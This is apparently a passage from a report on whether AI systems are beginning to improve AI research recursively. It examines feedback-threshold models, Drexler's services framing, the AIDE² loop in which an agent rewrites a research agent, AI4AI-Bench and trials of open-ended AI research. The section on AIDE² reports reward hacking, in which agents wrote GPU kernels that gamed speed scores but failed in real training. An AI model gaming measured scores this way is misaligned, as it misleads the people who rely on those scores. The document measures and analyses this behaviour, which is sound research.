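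Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent. They rely on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had by then gained about 16 points since early 2025. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, whereas the threshold would require roughly a twelvefold rise. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

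The fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens their conclusion about the present. The assumption about algorithmic progress is a bigger problem. They take a threefold annual gain from a 2024 study, but they also list a newer estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building models. If the tenfold estimate is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls from 15 percent per point to about 7 percent, below the engineers' reported gain of 9 percent. So the comparison can't reliably show whether AI research has passed the threshold. In a 2026 research note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, two of the coauthors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

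*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar condition by borrowing the reproduction number from epidemiology. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and improvements compound when it exceeds 1. In this model, a system with modest general ability could exceed 1 if its research skill fed back strongly into further improvement, while a much more capable system could stay below it.

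### Whether the products are general

Cunningham and colleagues also split capability, treated so far as one number, into a narrow kind that helps to improve algorithms and a broad kind that produces economic value. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms, which supports the claim that a loop can run on research skill alone.

The same split creates a problem for the other half of the argument. Better algorithms may do less and less for broad ability as they improve, for example because training data for practical fields is scarce. For broad capability to accelerate too, the condition needs an extra term, h:

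d + p × q + h > 1

Here h measures how the effect of algorithms on broad capability changes as the algorithms get better. If that effect is constant, h is zero and the two kinds of capability accelerate together. If d + p × q is 1.2 and h is −0.3, the total is 0.9, so algorithms would improve faster and faster while the growth of broad capability slowed.

Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They expect it in software, games, mathematics and other areas where a machine can check the answers. Progress could still spread later if, for example, a system optimizing only for benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields with little data.

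According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes the related objection that Chalmers conflates the capacity to design AI systems with intelligence. The AI-research argument avoids this mistake by distinguishing the two, but it then needs separate evidence that better design leads to broader ability. The training experiments described earlier give only partial support, since gains often spread between domains but sometimes came with losses elsewhere.

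Broad products could also strengthen the loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. A model useful only for AI research would earn little from customers in other fields, so its developer would depend on investors for more computing power. In their account, recursion doesn't require general ability, but general ability can help fund it.

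### Many services instead of one researcher

All these versions bring to mind a single AI system that builds its successor. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, K. Eric Drexler instead expected AI technology to improve recursively through many separate systems. He contrasted this with self-improvement inside one opaque agent.

*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI systems as providers of services, meaning that they perform tasks. Research and development is "a bunch of tasks to automate", so AI services can gradually take it over. One service might clean training data, another might tune kernels, and a third might look for errors in experiments. Each improvement becomes available to the people and programs developing the next service. No service has to redesign itself or understand the whole process.

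Separate services can speed up every part of training, so this arrangement also avoids the limit on how much time a faster kernel alone can save. Further gains would depend on the services improving again, including those that develop services.

Drexler also gave an unusual account of generality in a 2018 talk at EA Global. He described a steadily widening range of services that includes "the service of developing new services". If someone needs a system for a new task, that service can produce one. The collection is then general because it can extend itself to new tasks, even if every service in it is narrow.

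Someone or something still has to judge which lines of research are worth pursuing, because separate services can each improve their own measured result while nobody notices that a different line would be better. In Drexler's talk, human developers spot useful advances and build them into new services. If people keep that role, their judgment may come to limit progress. If an AI system takes it over, that system begins to resemble the automated researcher that Eth and Davidson describe, although it needn't be able to change itself.

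Applying the improver criterion to such a collection also requires deciding whether the improver is a single service or the whole collection. The collection could have become much better at improving AI systems over the past year even if no single service had become better at improving itself. To test this, researchers would have to give the same developers the old and new sets of services, with the same starting model and budget. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several research groups and finds that sharing improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single group is. Looking for recursion within one system or company could therefore miss a loop that spans several.

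## How loops aimed at AI research have performed

The best-documented loop aimed at AI research improves the scaffold of a research agent. Other experiments test abilities that a fuller loop would also need, such as redesigning a training algorithm or answering an open research question.

### A research agent that another agent rewrites

Srikanth and colleagues, who work at Weco AI, call their loop AIDE². The company's own research agent proposed the rewrites and served as the main comparison, so the results are the company's measurements of its own system.

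AIDE² consists of two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a model that the code trains. The agent edits the code, runs it, reads the score and tries again until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both its language model use and its experiments. It then submits one version of the code.

The outer loop tries to improve the research agent's own code. An outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far. A version's grade is its average score across all the tasks, measured on hidden data over several runs per task. The research agent sees only the public scores while it works. About a quarter of the graded but rejected rewrites had beaten the current best agent on those public scores. The outer agent does see the grades, though, and it had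 99 chances to raise them.

Because the budget is fixed, an agent can improve its grade only by using the same money better, and several of the accepted changes do this. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent chooses among five strategies, including cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It favors strategies that have done well but also returns to ones it has rarely tried. Every fifth step, it continues its best solution under a different strategy. The switch from full histories to short summaries, described earlier, made prompts between 7 and 50 times smaller on the benchmarks that Srikanth and colleagues used later. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent can afford more steps.

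The main run took eight days. The loop accepted seven of the 99 rewrites, and the best agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

Part of that rise may have come from a repair to the grading. For one task, the grading script crashed on every test case if a single one failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But since the starting agent didn't have the patch, it could have raised the final agent's grade without making the agent better at research.

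### How many changes luck would accept

Seven accepted changes look like steady progress, but a loop that keeps the highest score will accept some changes even if none of them helps. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calculates how many. Suppose that all 100 agents, the original and 99 rewrites, are equally good and that their grades differ only by luck. The second agent has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first. The third has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both, and so on, up to a 1 in 100 chance for the last. The expected number of acceptances is

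1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Under these assumptions, about one in nine useless runs would accept seven or more changes. Srikanth and colleagues completed two other runs, which accepted two and four changes. The three runs averaged 4.3 accepted changes, almost exactly what luck would produce.

The timing of the acceptances is more favorable to AIDE². If they were due to luck alone, most would come early, because a later agent has to beat the best of a larger group. AIDE² had five acceptances in the last three quarters of the run, compared with the average of about 1.4 expected from luck.

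The size of the rise is harder to interpret. By the calculation described earlier, the best of 100 equally good agents will appear to beat the original by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. Luck could therefore explain the whole rise of 0.075 if the standard deviation were 0.03, or a third of it if the standard deviation were 0.01. Srikanth and colleagues call differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, but that doesn't establish how close the standard deviation is to 0.03.

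The figure of 4.2 also depends on assumptions that AIDE² doesn't fully meet. The calculation treats the errors in the grades as independent, but every agent works on the same tasks, so their errors may be correlated. If the errors were identical, luck would produce no acceptances. Some rewrites had bugs and received no grade. If half of all rewrites had, the expected number would fall to 3.5. Other rewrites were clearly harmful and had little chance of being accepted by luck. One early rewrite scored only 0.565, when the best agent's grade was at least 0.703. The 4.2 is therefore only a reference point, and seven acceptances don't establish whether the loop worked.

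### Results on tasks outside the loop

Held-out tasks avoid this problem because the loop can't select an agent for being lucky on tasks it never used. Chance still affects held-out scores, but it is as likely to lower them as to raise them, provided researchers don't use those scores to choose which agents to report. Srikanth and colleagues tested the best agent from the first half of the main run (step 47) and the final one (step 85).

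They used four benchmarks. ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench contain, respectively, the programming contests and machine-learning competitions described earlier. FML-Bench contains machine-learning research problems in realistic codebases. WeatherBench 2 provides the data for a task in which the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model. The ± figures are standard errors, which indicate how much an average typically varies by chance.

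| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench (%) | Weather forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Final agent | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

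The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and on the first three the difference is much larger than chance variation. This is good evidence of a task gain. The final agent was also far ahead of the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, but the two were about equal on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench.

Weather forecasting is the most interesting test of whether the gains were general, because none of the tasks in the loop involved weather or physics. Both discovered agents arrived at the same family of changes to the weather model's numerical methods in all three of their attempts, while the starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution at most once. One task with three attempts is a small sample, but the consistency suggests that the new search method was useful outside the fields in which the loop developed it.

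The gain was broad, but every task gave the agent some code and a score to raise, so the benchmarks don't show whether the agent became better at choosing what to work on.

The table is also weak evidence of continued improvement. Between step 47 and the end of the run, the loop accepted two more changes, but only the ALE-Bench score rose clearly. The held-out results come from the run that accepted seven changes, so we can't tell from them how often the loop would produce such a good agent.

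Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, which were not among the tasks in the loop. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a training job. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran more than 2 percent faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half its speed-up there. The rate fell from 55 percent with the starting agent to 39 percent at step 47 and 32 percent at the end. The human-built agent's rate was 39 percent.

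With 38 combinations, the drop from 55 to 32 percent is about nine cases, and the final agent's lead over the human-built one is about three. It is unclear which rewrites caused the drop. One possible cause is an instruction, added to every prompt that asks for code, to prefer robust solutions because the score will depend on hidden data. If that was the cause, the loop produced an instruction that also helped with kernels, although it was not selected for its effect on them.

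### The ignition test

None of these results shows that the discovered agent is better at rewriting agents. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test, a swap test in which two improvers start from the same system with the same budget. One improver was the agent from step 47, and the other was the human-built agent that had driven the main run. Each ran the outer loop three times, for 50 steps per run, with the step-47 agent as the system to improve.

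The discovered agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780 and the human-built agent's at 0.782. The discovered agent reached its final range after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40. This could mean that the discovered agent improves agents faster, but each had only three runs, which varied too much to establish this, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

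The final grades may also not distinguish the improvers well. The main run had ended at 0.778, so three sets of runs with different histories all finished within 0.004 of one another. Perhaps Gemini 3 Flash, the model inside every research agent, can't do much better on these tasks with any scaffold. If so, a better improver would reach that limit in fewer steps but finish at the same grade, and the number of steps would be the more informative measure.

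The human-built agent is a demanding standard for the agent from step 47, which descends from a much simpler starting agent. To learn whether the loop's changes made that lineage better at improving agents, researchers would also need to test the starting agent in the same role. If it did much worse than the agent from step 47, the loop would have produced an improver gain, even though the agent from step 47 only matched the human-built one. AIDE² meets the retained-gain criterion but has not been shown to meet the improver criterion.

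### Redesigning how models learn

AIDE² changes only scaffolds. To produce better models, an automated researcher would also have to improve training. *AI4AI-Bench*, by Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), measures how well current agents do this. It has ten research projects, each with working code for a different method, such as training a model by reinforcement learning or shrinking a finished model by removing weights. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the method and can check its ideas against a quick, rough score. The researchers then keep only the code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and test the resulting model with an evaluation that the agent couldn't run.

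They compare each result with the project's original code, run in the same way. On their scale, a useless model scores 0, the original method scores 0.1 and a perfect model scores 1. Results better than the original receive

0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the remaining distance to perfection)

For example, the original method for removing weights leaves a model with a perplexity of 53.4. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and 1 is perfect. A submission that lowers it to 16.2 covers 30 percent of the distance to 1 on a logarithmic scale and scores 0.37.

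Chi and colleagues tested six systems at various levels of reasoning effort, in 290 total attempts. The average score was 0.166, or about 7 percent of the distance from the original method to perfection. Claude Opus 5, the best system, averaged 0.250, or about 17 percent. The result was worse than the original method in 124 attempts, though many were only slightly worse.

The low averages partly reflect the scale. No model can predict text perfectly, so nobody could score 1 on that task, and without a human comparison it is hard to know what a good researcher would achieve in four hours. Scores also differed by the kind of change the agents made. Of the 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 kept the way the model learns and altered such things as the length of training or the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The other 122 changed how the model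 learns, for example by replacing the rule for updating its weights. These 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

Stronger systems attempted the deeper changes more often, so those changes may not have caused the higher scores. Between the lowest and highest reasoning-effort settings, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns also rose, from 8 to 64 percent, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Agents may therefore know more about training algorithms than their usual choices suggest.

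Chi and colleagues consider algorithms especially important for recursive self-improvement (RSI) because a better algorithm can benefit every later training run. But their highest scores came from a change that not every later run could use. In one project, a model learns to solve puzzle boards through reinforcement learning. The agents that achieved perfect scores replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated many boards, computed the best move at every step and trained the model to copy those moves. This works only where a program can find the best move, so it wouldn't help train a model for legal work. Without that project, the two averages are 0.182 and 0.128, and the advantage of changing how the model learns shrinks by almost half.

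A score on this benchmark roughly measures g(S, I), where S is the original project and I is the agent that improves it. Every agent starts from the same code and has the same amount of time, although their spending varies widely. Claude Opus 5's lead over Claude Sonnet 5, which averaged 0.145, is therefore evidence that Opus 5 is a better improver in this domain. But the experiment compares finished products from AI companies, so it can't show whether either system's skill came from a self-improvement loop. Running the benchmark on an agent before and after it rewrote itself would show whether the rewriting improved its skill.

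### Research without a score to raise

In all of these experiments, people had already decided what to improve and how to measure it. Much research begins earlier, with a question and no agreed test of the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. They asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data.

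Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate funds for GPUs. The agents handled the engineering well, although 9 of 11 collaborators predicted before the study that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired failing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People did step in to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable draft.

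The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They considered the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but found the experiments poorly chosen and the conclusions unsupported. The agents had dropped their more ambitious ideas after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both used less than half of their model budget.

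Better criticism wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the AI reviewers the agents consulted had already raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a different experiment or a new approach. This is fairly direct evidence of weak research taste, and it suggests that judging a finished paper may be easier for current models than deciding what to do next.

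GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own scaffold, failed in similar ways when given the same question about tables. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas, which left little for testing the best one at a larger scale. It did find and use a real dataset of the right kind, which the first agent had mostly failed to do.

Kirgis and colleagues also tried a step of self-improvement. After early trial runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to rewrite the scaffold to keep the failures from happening again. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to fix the underlying problems.

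Differences in testing probably explain much of the contrast with AIDE². AIDE² could try 99 rewrites, score each one and discard nearly all of them. Testing 99 scaffolds on one of these research questions could cost about $300,000 in model use, and an expert would have to read 99 papers. Each trial would also take days, so repeated testing is a poor substitute for research taste here.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that RSI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. The results may not apply to stronger models, because the team couldn't test Anthropic's best one and hasn't yet run its planned experiments with Claude Opus 5.

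A more basic uncertainty is how much of AI development requires this kind of research. If companies can make most of their progress by raising well-defined scores, the gains in AIDE² are more relevant than the rejected papers. But if progress depends on choosing new questions, a loop could keep improving its scores while people still had to do the hardest part.

### What AI companies report about their own research

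AI companies have evidence from far more research than any of these experiments cover, but their published figures mostly measure the work AI does, not whether it has become better at improving AI. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, in which a model tries to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Success rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours.

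Both are task gains. Reproducing a paper is useful practice for research, but the code and the right answer already exist. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and uses evidence from inside the company instead.

The best-known internal figure, the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes, has a similar weakness. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint as Claude produced more code. Suppose a project used to take ten days: four for writing code, three for reviewing it and three for running experiments. If AI cuts the writing to half a day but the extra code doubles the review time, the project still takes nine and a half days, so the research is only about 5 percent faster even though AI writes nearly all the code.

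Kirgis and colleagues point out that Anthropic also treats Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions as evidence of self-improvement. A language model judges those sessions, so the measured rate depends on how well that model recognizes good work. Even if its judgments were perfect, a higher success rate would be a task gain. It would show an improver gain only if the sessions consisted of improving AI systems from comparable starting points.

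One of OpenAI's claims comes closer to describing a loop because it involves one model helping to train another. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and saved the company's researchers several weeks. They also note that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this contribution.

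Even if the saving was real, this step didn't produce a better researcher. Luna averaged 0.117 on AI4AI-Bench, and Sol averaged 0.191. The lower score isn't a failing in Luna, since companies make smaller models to be cheaper. But for the loop to continue through the models themselves, a model would have to help produce a successor better than itself at AI research.

A company could measure this directly by giving an older and a newer model the same unfinished training project, computing power and hours of human help, then comparing the models they produce. Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up a training program, described earlier, is close to this design, but it measures only the speed of training. A broader test of research would have to measure how good the trained models are. To attribute any improvement to recursion, the company would also need to know how much of the newer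 model's advantage came from the older model's work.
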